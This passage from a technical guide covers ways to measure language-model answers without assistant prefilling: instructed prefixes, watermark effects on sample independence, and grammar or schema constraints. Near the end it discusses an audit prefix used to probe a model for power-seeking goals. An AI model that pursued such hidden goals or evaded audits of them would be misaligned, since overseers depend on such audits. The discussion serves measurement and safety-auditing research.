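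*Look at the Text* found that written answers also held up better than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens already agreed with its text, for which the two methods were about equally robust. The models in that paper are old, but Gemma figures from 2026 point in a similar direction. The probability of the opening token fell by a factor of about three million between the first and twentieth ranks, while the share of correct final answers stayed nearly flat, so an opening token's probability can be a very poor predictor of the final answer.

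An experimenter who wants to measure a model's written answers can sample complete replies without a prefix, classify them and apply the standard error formula to the counts. The classifier also needs checking, because in *My Answer is C*, simple string matching classified only 55% of the survey replies correctly, while a small model trained on labelled examples classified 99% correctly.

Asking the model to state a probability changes the prompt, and the stated number is itself sampled, so a second request may return a different one. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) contrasts stated probabilities with token probabilities and cites Gu and colleagues (2024), who found token probabilities more accurate on health questions, especially for smaller models. This is weak evidence about current models. Experimenters can test stated probabilities on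 a few prompts by counting how often the answer appears in ordinary replies. If the stated probability is 80% but 60 of 100 replies give that answer, the standard error of about 5 percentage points is far too small to explain the difference.

### Whether Claude's watermark makes draws dependent

The standard errors above assume that each reply is an independent draw. Anthropic's text watermark may break that assumption on Claude models.

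Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and a few preceding words now determine choices that used to depend on an ordinary random number. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The comparison is fair for a single reply, but in repeated sampling, hundreds of replies can reach the same words under the same key, which is more like starting every game from the same digit.

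Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a tournament:

1. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution, after applying temperature and top_p.
2. A hash of the key and the preceding tokens (four in their experiments) gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1.
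3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance settles ties.
4. The winners meet again with new scores until one token is left.

The usual guarantee is that the watermark doesn't distort the model's probabilities. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) formally defines this as picking each token, averaged over random seeds, with exactly the probability the model gave it. But repeating one prompt doesn't average over seeds, because the key and the preceding tokens stay the same. Take a single round between two candidates, where token X has probability 0.8 and token Y has 0.2.

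| Score of X | Score of Y | How often the method picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

The four cases are equally likely and average 0.20, as the guarantee requires. But with a fixed key, every draw from a given prompt falls into the same case. In the last case, 500 draws would give roughly 0.36, and 5,000 draws would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives that a shared choice like this multiplies the variance of a count over n draws by 1 + (n − 1)c, where c is the correlation between two replies. In this example c is 0.08, so at n = 500 the variance is about 41 times larger and the standard error is 0.11 instead of 0.018. More draws barely reduce that error. SynthID-Text normally runs many rounds (30 in most experiments by Dathathri and colleagues, who acknowledge "some reduction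 to inter-response diversity").

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, drawing ten replies per question. With SynthID-Text, all ten replies were identical for 27% of trivia questions that asked for reasoning before the answer, compared with under 1% for schemes that keep replies independent. With a different watermark, the default in the serving program vLLM, all ten short trivia answers from a Qwen model were identical for 99.9% of questions, compared with 36% without a watermark. Adding a random string to each prompt lowered the 99.9% only to 81%. Set phrases such as "The answer is" make the few tokens just before the answer the same across replies, whatever came earlier, and an experimenter who measures what follows a stem is measuring at such a point.

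It is less clear whether this happens on Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on all of its current models as of early December 2026. The November 3 release notes added Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. Anthropic reports no effect on the content or quality of replies, but that does not show that replies are independent of one another. It has not published how many preceding tokens the watermark uses, how many keys there are or how often they change. If every request used a fresh key, separate requests would average over seeds and the problem would disappear.

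Desyatirikov's audit is some evidence against fresh keys. Claude had to write out a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits, and only the last digit varied. On Fable 5.1, which was watermarked, the average share of the favourite fruit differed by 0.57 between the most and least favourable digits. On Sonnet 5, which was not yet watermarked, the difference was 0.12. By November 8 Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked too, and its difference on the same prompts had risen to 0.47, with a pattern across digits much like Fable's. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear shift, although Anthropic also listed it as watermarked.

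The planned test on Fable was inconclusive because the model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across digits, and a Qwen model without a watermark also produced a difference of 0.59. The change in Sonnet 5 is harder to dismiss because its prompts were identical and it refused no requests. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible cause.

Until Anthropic publishes more, reports of counts sampled from Claude should warn that the true error may exceed the standard error. If the tokens just before the answer are the same for every question in a test, a fixed key could favour the same letter throughout. Shuffling the order of the options and averaging over the orders reduces this risk.

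Anthropic says that replies from Haiku 4.5 and a few other older models may not reliably carry the watermark when the request sets a non-default temperature. An experimenter can therefore run one batch at the default temperature and one at 0.99, a change that by itself moves a probability of 0.8 by only about 0.002. A difference of several standard errors between the two estimates would suggest that the watermark is affecting the results. Close agreement would be weak evidence that it isn't, because replies at 0.99 may still carry the watermark.

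## Instructing the model to begin with a given text

Rejection sampling is impractical for long prefixes because the model almost never writes them without being asked. The usual alternative is an instructed prefix, a request in the user or system message that the model begin its reply with a given text. The experimenter keeps only the replies that do. The compliance rate is the share of replies that begin exactly with the instructed prefix. At a rate of 84%, a hundred usable replies take about 120 short requests, which cost roughly 30 cents at Opus 5 prices. Rejection sampling would cost about $38,000 for the ten-token prefix in the earlier example. Changing the prompt accounts for the entire saving, but it also causes most of the method's weaknesses.

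### Writing the instruction

The instruction should contain the exact prefix, clearly marked off, and tell the model to carry on from it. For example:

> Begin your reply with the text inside the tags, copied exactly but without the tags. Continue from its last word as part of the same reply.

Without the last sentence, the model may treat the prefix as a heading and start over below it. Tags are safer than quotation marks, which the model may copy into its reply. Published prompts are often blunter. *ThinkPilot* (2025) searches for text that steers a model's reasoning and uses another model to judge the results. The judge's prompt forbids any preface and requires the reply to begin with "Analysis Conclusion:".

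Anthropic recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid, and giving the reason for a request. Only the first recommendation suits an instructed prefix. A reason such as "a program will read your reply" gives the model new information about its situation, which can change the answer as well as the opening.

Putting the instruction in the system message leaves the user's question unchanged, which is convenient if the experiment has no system prompt of its own. In a long conversation, the last user message is probably a better place, because models gradually stop following early instructions. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested eleven models in simulated 50-turn conversations. When the first message set a single rule about style or format, average accuracy in following it fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven,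 lost at most 12%. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one.

The prefix must also be compatible with the rest of the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) points out that IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, contained an item that required the model to repeat a sentence with its commas and also to avoid commas. An experiment that requires both a one-word answer and a twelve-word prefix contradicts itself in the same way.

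Instructions that mean the same thing can produce different compliance rates. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) studies this with 100 short tasks, each with an exact word count, and phrases the count in several equivalent ways while holding each model's settings fixed. The same design works for a prefix. The experimenter writes three or four versions of the instruction, runs each on the same 50 prompts, and chooses the one with the highest compliance rate before looking at any answers. If the answers differ between versions by more than sampling error, the wording is affecting the result, and the write-up should report the spread.

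### Sorting the replies

A program should compare the start of each reply with the prefix, character by character. A language model is a worse judge of this. GPT-oss-120B, which Canaverde and colleagues used to check replies, wrongly failed 11.5% of the test answers that did follow a rule. Each kind of reply needs its own treatment:

- **Exact matches.** Check that the next character doesn't extend the last word of the prefix, remove the prefix by its length, and analyse the rest. The model has written the prefix itself, so the returned text always includes it, whatever the provider does with real prefills.
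- **Near matches**, such as the right words in bold, curly quotation marks for straight ones, or "The answer is" in place of "Answer:". These count as failures in the compliance rate. An experimenter can report a second, looser rate that forgives formatting, but should fix the rule before collecting data.
- **Preambles**, such as "Sure! Answer: B". Anthropic suggests stripping these afterwards, which is fine if the prefix only sets the format. In a measurement of what follows the prefix, the B now depends on "Sure!" as well, so the reply should be left out.
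- **Refusals.** Count them separately from other failures, because a model that declines to write an opening has responded to its content.

Anthropic also suggests retrying when a reply doesn't have the required format. For a single prompt, retrying until the prefix appears gives the same distribution as filtering a large batch, but the experimenter can calculate the compliance rate only if the script logs the failures. Over many prompts, the two procedures give different averages because filtering gives more weight to prompts with high compliance, while retrying can collect the same number of replies for each.

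Developers now train models on instructions of this kind. For example, the IFTrain training set includes a checkable rule to start the response with a specified word (*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, 2026). But good results on familiar rules may not carry over to new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) introduced 58 new checkable constraints and found that most models had overfitted to the small set in existing tests. Success with a one-word opening is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will copy 25 words that stop mid-sentence, and the experimenter has to measure how often it copies the actual prefix.

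### Wrappers that add the instruction

Some software adds the instruction automatically, so that code written for prefilling still runs on Claude 4.6. *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, by ProAndMax, describes anthropic-compat, a package that wraps Anthropic's official client library. The user changes only one import line. If the last message in a request has the assistant role, the wrapper removes it and adds an instruction to the system prompt to start the response with the removed message's exact text. In the post's example, the user asks the model to extract a name and prefills the start of a JSON object, up to the opening quotation mark of the name.

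ProAndMax writes that "the output is the same", but gives no comparison of outputs. The package's 32 tests may well show that the software converts requests correctly, but they can't show that the model gives the same distribution of replies, which depends on the model and the prompt. This may not matter for an application that only needs valid JSON. In an experiment, however, a script with a prefilled message in its source code no longer prefills anything, and a later reader of the code could easily miss the change. The caller should also check whether the returned text includes the prefix, since older code often adds the prefix back, which would duplicate it.

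An experimenter working with several models can explicitly choose between prefilling and an instruction for each one. LiteLLM's `get_model_info` function returns a `supports_assistant_prefill` field. A script can prefill where this field is true, use an instruction where it is false, and record which method produced each reply. Results from the two methods belong in separate columns.

### What the kept replies measure

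Let x be the original prompt, x′ the same prompt with the instruction added, p the prefix and r the rest of the reply. Direct prefilling samples from P(r | x, p). With an instructed prefix the model writes p itself, and after the experimenter has discarded the other replies, the rest follow

P(r | x′, p) = P(p, r | x′) ÷ P(p | x′)

The denominator is the compliance rate. The division is the same as in rejection sampling, with x′ in place of x throughout. Even at 100% compliance, when the filter discards nothing, the result is P(r | x′, p), which can differ from P(r | x, p) by any amount. High compliance is therefore no evidence that the substitute agrees with direct prefilling.

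As in rejection sampling, the filter matches text rather than a fixed token sequence. One reply that begins with the given text is enough if the API returns logprobs and the model doesn't reason first.

### Bounds when some replies don't comply

Suppose 500 requests produce 420 replies that begin with the prefix, a compliance rate of 84%, and 252 of the 420 choose option X. It is tempting to report that the model chooses X 60% of the time. But the 60% describes only the replies that complied, and the other 80 may differ from them systematically. If none of the 80 chose X, the rate over all replies would be 252/500, or 50.4%. If all of them did, it would be 332/500, or 66.4%. In general, with compliance rate c and a rate q among compliant replies:

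c × q ≤ rate over all replies ≤ c × q + (1 − c)

This interval is 1 − c wide, here 16 points, and collecting more replies doesn't narrow it. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors to account for sampling error gives a range of about 46% to 71%.

Reading the 80 discarded replies can narrow the interval. If 50 of them answer the question in some other form and 10 of those choose X, only 30 replies remain unknown, and the rate over all replies lies between 52.4% and 58.4%. This narrower interval applies if the target is the model's choice regardless of how its reply begins. If the target is the choice the model would make if every reply began with the prefix, the answers in the discarded replies don't show what that choice would be, and the wider interval still applies. Neither interval has to contain the direct-prefilling rate, since both describe replies to x′.

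The bounds matter most in comparisons. Suppose a second model complies 98% of the time and chooses X in 52% of its compliant replies. Its interval runs from 51.0% to 53.0%, entirely inside the first model's. The eight-point gap between 60% and 52% could therefore come from which replies the filter removed. Experimenters should report the compliance rate for every model and condition, not only an average.

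### How the added instruction changes the content

An instruction about the first few words can change the whole reply. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, with and without small restrictions on wording. When told to leave out conversational openers such as "Certainly!", Qwen-2.5-7B gave replies that GPT-4o rated 40% less comprehensive in side-by-side comparisons, and their average length fell from 448 words to 113. Llama-3.1-8B's replies were rated 18% less comprehensive. Banning a punctuation mark or a common word reduced the comprehensiveness of the seven models' replies by between 17% and 48% on average, also by GPT-4o's ratings.

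The models could still write full answers under the restriction. When Llama and Mistral models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without the banned item, they kept over 90% of the original length. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the instruction changes the model's plan for the reply, because they could predict a reply's length from the model's internal state before it wrote anything, and the restricted and unrestricted replies diverged within one to three tokens. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, showed no consistent loss.

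These are mostly small models, and an instruction that removes an opening isn't the same as one that supplies it. Still, a model can comply with an instruction and lose content as a result. The models obeyed most of the restrictions more than 90% of the time and lost content anyway. The loss was also easy to overlook when replies were scored separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge found an average drop of 3.5% when it scored each reply on its own and 23% when it saw both replies together.

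### Words that the user asked for

A prefilled opening is already in the assistant turn, so the model continues it as its own text. With an instructed prefix, the same words first appear in the prompt, as something the user or operator wants the model to say. The instruction itself then makes the model more likely to write them, whatever the question is.

In the 2024 forum thread *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a developer building a benchmark wanted an OpenAI model to answer a question about its favourite food by continuing the text "Cake! The reason why is because". The developer ruled out "some hacky prompting solution", and another user answered that only an older, non-chat model could do it. Prompting wouldn't suit this benchmark because a model asked to begin by praising cake can infer that the user wants a case for cake and write one. The continuation would then measure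 how well the model argues on request, whereas the developer wanted to know what it would say after apparently committing itself to an answer.

This is much less of a problem with neutral prefixes. Telling the model to begin with "Answer:" gives it no hint about which answer the user would like, although it does show that the user wants a short one.

### Hidden reasoning before the first visible word

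A model that reasons before replying reads the instruction first, so it may reason about how to comply. This can't happen with direct prefilling when reasoning is off. If some replies don't comply, discarding them also favours reasoning that tends to lead to the prefix, as in rejection sampling. This selection effect disappears as compliance approaches 100%, but the model still takes the instruction into account when it reasons.

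Switching reasoning off removes the difference but may reduce compliance. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using any of a list of forbidden words. When the prompt stated the ban, gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time with reasoning on and 72.2% with reasoning off. If an instructed prefix behaved the same way, the interval from the previous section would widen from about 3 points to about 28. If a model allows both settings, an experimenter should measure compliance in each before choosing.

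### Taking the opening back

A model can write the required words and then abandon the position they express, as also happens with direct prefilling. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prefix praised blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 finished the passage, inserted a line below it and added that its own choice would be indie games. In 12% of trials where the prefilled answer opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 moved away from the prefilled position but did not identify the text as inserted when asked afterwards.

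An instructed model has more room than a prefilled one to contradict the text it begins with. Once it has produced the requested words, it has met the request and isn't committed to the view they express. It may also plan the reversal before it writes the first word. The experimenter should therefore let replies run to their natural end and classify the final position. A reply that begins with the prefix and ends by contradicting it still counts as compliant, so the experimenter should report the rate of these reversals separately from the compliance rate.

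### Prefilling and prompting on multiple-choice tests

The most detailed comparison of prefilling with a prompt instruction concerns the short stem before an answer letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 tests, which ranged from general knowledge and reading comprehension to commonsense, science and logic. They scored every model in three ways:

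1. In plain first-token reading, they took the probabilities at the start of the reply, ignored everything except the answer labels, and chose the most probable label.
2. In the prompting condition, they added "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt, then read the first token as before.
3. In the prefilling condition, they placed "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " at the start of the assistant turn and read the next token.

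The table gives the average change in accuracy over the 14 tests, in percentage points, compared with plain first-token reading.

| Model | Prompting | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Gemma-7B | +8.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +23.1 | +25.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | −4.0 | +3.4 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −4.1 | +3.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | +3.7 | +7.3 |

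Prefilling raised the average score of all eight models, while the instruction lowered it for four of them. The gap between the two methods was about 3 to 7 points. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, prefilling cut Gemma-7B's score from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Gemma's gains were large because both Gemma models had opened every reply with "The". When Cappelletti and colleagues looked at the whole vocabulary instead of only the labels, the most probable first token was therefore never a valid answer. After the prefix, the most probable token was a valid answer on 99% of MMLU questions for Gemma-2-9B and 56% for Gemma-7B. The rate rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B but reached only 41% for Phi-4, and on one test it fell from 94% to 72% for Ministral. The prefix as printed ends in a space, which may account for some of these failures.

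Prefilling also generally improved calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. The calibration error for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU fell from 0.206 to 0.129. Ten prefixes, from "I choose: " to a sentence of over twenty words, mostly gave similar accuracy.

The results for Zephyr and Phi-4 have probably been swapped on three tests. On the reading test RACE, the default prefix gives Zephyr 87.3% and Phi-4 73.4%, but the averages over ten prefixes, including the default, are 73.4% for Zephyr and 87.2% for Phi-4, with a spread of less than half a point. The same reversal appears on two other tests. Swapping the results back moves the averages in the table by less than two points and doesn't change the sign of any.

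The study doesn't test the substitute this section describes, because its instruction asked for an answer letter alone, not a reply that opens with the prefix. The comparison therefore changes both the method and the format of the reply. Cappelletti and colleagues report how often the first token was a valid label with and without prefilling, but not with the instruction, so the instruction's compliance rate is unknown. They also compare accuracies, and two methods can have the same accuracy while giving different probabilities to each option. The tests are in English, the models are small and don't reason before answering, and none of the tasks asks a model to continue a statement it disagrees with. The study is good evidence that a prompt instruction can shift a first-token measurement by several points in either direction, but it gives little indication of how far an instructed prefix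 would shift it on a current model.

### Asking compared with inserting in reasoning models

In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models to think in a specified language. In a second condition, they also started the model's reasoning with a sentence in that language saying that it would now think in it. On competition mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 used the requested language 46% of the time when only asked and 98% of the time with the inserted sentence, but its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%.

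Compliance also depended heavily on the requested language. The model usually followed a request to think in Russian, but when asked for French it almost always thought in English. Filtering the replies by language would therefore leave plenty of Russian reasoning and almost no French, and an average over the languages would mostly reflect those in which the model usually complied. The lower accuracy with the inserted sentence is at least partly a real property of the model, which reasons less well outside English. The 26% came from runs in which the model had often ignored the request, so it did not measure accuracy in the requested language.

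*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) found a similar advantage for insertion on IFEval. Reasoning models followed more of the instructions in a prompt when the experimenters also inserted text at the start of the reasoning, even if the prompt already contained a reminder. Both studies used models whose reasoning the experimenter can edit, so the method doesn't work on hosted models that no longer accept prefilling.

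### Where an instructed prefix is good enough

An instructed prefix works best for controlling format. If the goal is a reply that a program can parse, the compliance rate directly measures success, and failures are visible. The format request may still lower the quality of the answer, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared six models on three tasks and four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and only 55.7% of replies followed the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking three open-weight models for JSON on school mathematics problems barely lowered accuracy, or even raised it. Most of the loss there came from forcing the decoder to follow a grammar. The effect seems to depend on the model, so a short test with and without the request is worthwhile. If accuracy falls, the model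 can answer freely first and put its answer into the format in a second request. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues preserved most of the content with a similar two-step rewriting.

The method can be used, with care, to read the token after a neutral stem such as "Answer:". Compliance should be close to 100%, reasoning should be off or at least measured, and the write-up should say that the probabilities were measured with the instruction in the prompt. Differences of a few points between models are too small to interpret, because a simple instruction shifted the results so much in the multiple-choice study.

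The method is weak when the prefix is something the model wouldn't normally say. One of the audit instructions that Ahlqvist and colleagues restricted to Haiku 4.5 has the auditor start the target model's thought with "To achieve my long-term goals most effectively, I" and observe how the model continues. If the auditor instead asked a newer model to begin its reply with those words, a power-seeking continuation could be fiction written to order, and a harmless one could be the model's way of safely satisfying an odd request. A refusal would drop out of the sample. None of these outcomes would show whether the model has power-seeking goals.

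## Restricting the answer with a schema, grammar or tool

Constrained decoding software blocks every token that would break a schema or grammar, so it can control how an answer begins even when the model wouldn't follow an instruction to begin that way. A schema describes a data structure, such as a JSON object whose only field must contain "yes" or "no". A grammar is a set of rules for which strings are valid. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the feature for all Claude models, including those that no longer accept forced tool calls.

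### How blocking works

1. **Compile.** The software turns the schema or grammar into an automaton, a program that tracks which outputs are still possible. Anthropic stores the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use, so the first request with a new schema is slower.
2. **Block.** Before each token, the automaton identifies those that can't lead to a valid output, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes, and the software sets their probabilities to zero.
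3. **Rescale.** The software divides each remaining probability by their total, Z, so that they sum to one.
4. **Sample.** It draws a token, updates the automaton and returns to step 2.

### A fixed opening followed by free text

A grammar can force a reply to begin with "Answer:", however unlikely that opening is, and then allow anything. The rest of the reply follows P(rest of reply | prompt, prefix), as in direct prefilling. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used this kind of constraint to make open-weight models begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally raised accuracy on two mathematics tests, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6% worse on one of them.

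The match is exact only if the tokens and the prompt are also the same. A grammar usually constrains text, and several token sequences can spell the same text. In the planet example, the model opens with the token "Answer" with probability 0.02 and the token "A" with probability 0.03. Both are valid ways to start writing "Answer:", so the software could choose "A" about 60% of the time and then have to spell the rest in unusual pieces, which is the partial token problem again. Software that inserts the forced text whole, with its normal tokens, avoids this problem.

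Anthropic changes the prompt by automatically adding a system prompt that explains the expected format. On Claude, the prefix also has to go inside JSON. The experimenter can define one string field with a simple regular expression that matches the prefix followed by any text. The model then continues the prefix, but the prefix comes after a brace, a field name and a quotation mark.

GPT-5 offers a closer substitute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a custom tool can receive raw text without a JSON wrapper, and a grammar can restrict that text. The model is still writing input for a tool, though, and its prompt includes the tool's name and description, so both should be neutral.

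### How blocking distorts the choice between answers

Suppose the only allowed answers are "yes" and "not applicable". The model assigns probability 0.10 to "yes" as the first word and 0.60 to "not", but only 0.01 to "applicable" after "not". It would usually continue with something else, such as "not sure".

| Answer | Probability in ordinary replies | Conditioning on the allowed answers | Step-by-step blocking |
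|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.10 | 94% | 14% |
| not applicable | 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 6% | 86% |

Conditioning divides each answer's probability by the answers' total, 0.106. Blocking compares only the first tokens, so "yes" gets 0.10 ÷ 0.70. Once the software has drawn "not", it must write "applicable" and can't go back to "yes".

Blocking gives a complete answer its ordinary probability divided by the product of the Z values along its path. For "yes" this is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, and for "not applicable" it is 0.006 ÷ (0.70 × 0.01). The results match conditioning only if the product of Z values is the same for every allowed answer. One-token answers share a single Z, so labelling the options A and B removes the distortion if the model is equally likely to stop after either letter, but it also changes the question's wording.

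The error can be large even with a simple grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, consider strings of five binary digits in which a string starting with 0 must be all zeros. If the model finds all strings equally likely, each of the 17 valid ones should have probability 1/17. Blocking invalid tokens instead produces 00000 half the time, because half of all five-digit strings start with 0.

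An exact correction multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to produce a valid output without constraints. That chance is 1 for "yes" and 0.01 for "not", which restores the 94%. For a large grammar, the calculation covers every valid continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Grammar-aligned decoding approximates the correction by resampling. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict it. Averaged over their grammars, this model's output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than that of blocking, by a standard distance measure. It took at most 1.25 times as long as blocking, while resampling took up to 20 times as long.

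These corrections require control of the decoder, which hosted APIs don't allow. If only a few answers are allowed, an experimenter can use rejection sampling instead. In the example, 10.6% of ordinary replies are valid, so each usable reply takes about nine or ten requests. If the API returns logprobs, a single reply that begins with "not" may be enough, because its logprob lists could contain all three probabilities.

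### What a schema adds to the question

A field name can act as an instruction because the model writes the name before the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, kept the prompt fixed and changed the name of a reasoning field from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. On a harder test, many effects were smaller or unclear. An experimenter should choose a neutral name, keep it the same in every condition, and repeat part of the experiment with another neutral name.

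The order of fields matters for the same reason. If the answer comes before the explanation, the explanation can't influence it. Anthropic's API generates required fields before optional ones, so a schema that lists an optional explanation before a required answer still produces the answer first. Marking both as required keeps the intended order. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may also cause Claude to refuse, and Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

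A list of allowed answers may also leave the model no way to decline. In the example, 89% of ordinary replies would give neither "yes" nor "not applicable", but every constrained reply gives one of them. Adding "none of these" lets the model decline but also changes the question. The simplest safeguard is to run a sample without the constraint and report how often the reply falls outside the list.

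On Claude, a safety refusal overrides the schema, and the request still returns the normal success code, with `refusal` as the stop reason. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also describes refusals that a program can detect. Before parsing a reply, a script should check whether it is a refusal or hit the token limit. Claude can also return a listed value with different capitalization, so the script should ignore case when comparing values.

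### Reasoning before the restricted answer

When a model reasons first and the grammar covers only the visible reply, every run produces an answer, which avoids the selection effect of rejection sampling. In the earlier planet example, a grammar that forces "Answer:" after the reasoning would give B 72.5% of the time instead of 92%, if the grammar doesn't alter the reasoning.

Without hidden reasoning, a model can't work through a problem before answering if the schema contains only an answer field. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out partial results, and that a rigid schema can lead to a wrong answer in a valid format. The safest remedy in *The Format Tax* was to let the model answer freely and format the answer in a second request, as suggested earlier. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model,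 task and format and worsened it in two, while hidden reasoning improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. Both remedies produce an answer after reasoning, so they don't suit an experiment about the model's immediate answer.

### Does the constraint itself lower accuracy?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format. The company dottxt replied that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained runs was unfair. Later studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens.

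*The Format Tax* found that most of the accuracy loss came from requesting the format in the prompt. With the same prompt, blocking tokens that would break the format raised the share of valid replies to 92.2% and lowered average accuracy by only another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it without blocking.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the constraint allows that answer. This is because blocking divides the probabilities of allowed tokens by Z, which is never above 1. The results of their tests on eleven open-weight models matched this, and the most consistent gains came from ruling out impossible answers, such as strings of the wrong length.

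That result is compatible with the distortion described above. If "yes" is correct in the example, blocking raises its probability from 10% to 14%, as the proof requires. But "yes" is about 17 times as likely as "not applicable" in ordinary replies and only a sixth as likely under blocking. The proof applies to a score that counts every reply outside the format as wrong, not to a measurement of which allowed answer the model prefers.

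The proof also doesn't cover a grammar that changes the reasoning, which may explain why results still differ. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforcing the grammar lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. One very low early score for Qwen came from a token limit that cut off its reasoning, not from the grammar.

Newer commercial models mostly handle structured formats better. In *The Format Tax*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average, with or without enforced JSON. GPT-5.4-nano also handled JSON well, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when a grammar enforced XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar.

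*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested three commercial models on 115 items, always with the schema in the prompt. When the provider also enforced the schema, the accuracy of the extracted values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, which could be noise in a sample this small. The share of replies that passed the JSON check rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Experimenters should therefore validate each reply even when the provider promises a valid format.

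### Schemas and tools compared with prefilling

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared a prefix with a schema in *Survey Response Generation*. They used eight methods to have ten open-weight models predict how people with given characteristics had answered political surveys, generating 32 million simulated answers. In one, they read the next token after "My answer is", with the vocabulary restricted to the response options. In another, they used a JSON schema that allowed only those options.

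The table shows how much each method improved agreement with the real respondents, compared with reading the first token without a prefix. Agreement is measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Survey | After "My answer is" | JSON choice |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 vote | +0.013 | +0.148 |
| Germany, 2017 vote | +0.069 | +0.242 |
| Germany, 2025 vote | +0.059 | +0.218 |
| United States, 2021 attitudes | −0.021 | +0.015 |

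The JSON answers also changed less when the options were reworded or reversed. For the largest models, agreement between versions was 0.74 with JSON and 0.32 with the prefix, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results favour the schema for predicting people's answers, and they show that replacing a prefix with a schema can change the results substantially. They don't show which method better measures what the model itself would say.

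A tool call also did better than prefilling in the agent study mentioned earlier, *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*. With prefilled programs, three open-weight models completed one of 192 attempts. Later runs put the start of the program in the input and required the model to return the rest as a tool argument, and the models completed 66 of 189 attempts. The prefilled runs used an older Qwen model and an earlier selection of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

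The study's likely explanation is that a tool argument keeps the program separate from ordinary text and reasoning tags. A tool call is therefore the better way to get a usable program, but it can't replace measuring how a model continues its own text, because the start of the program is no longer in the model's turn.

### Missing logprobs

Adding a schema can also stop the API from returning logprobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user sent GPT-5.1 the message "Hello!" with reasoning off and got logprobs for nine tokens. The same request with a JSON schema returned an empty list and no error. The user saw the same problem on GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.1 returned logprobs with a schema. This is one user's report, but it includes code worth running on GPT-6 before designing an experiment around logprobs. If the list is empty, the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities by counting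 repeated replies.

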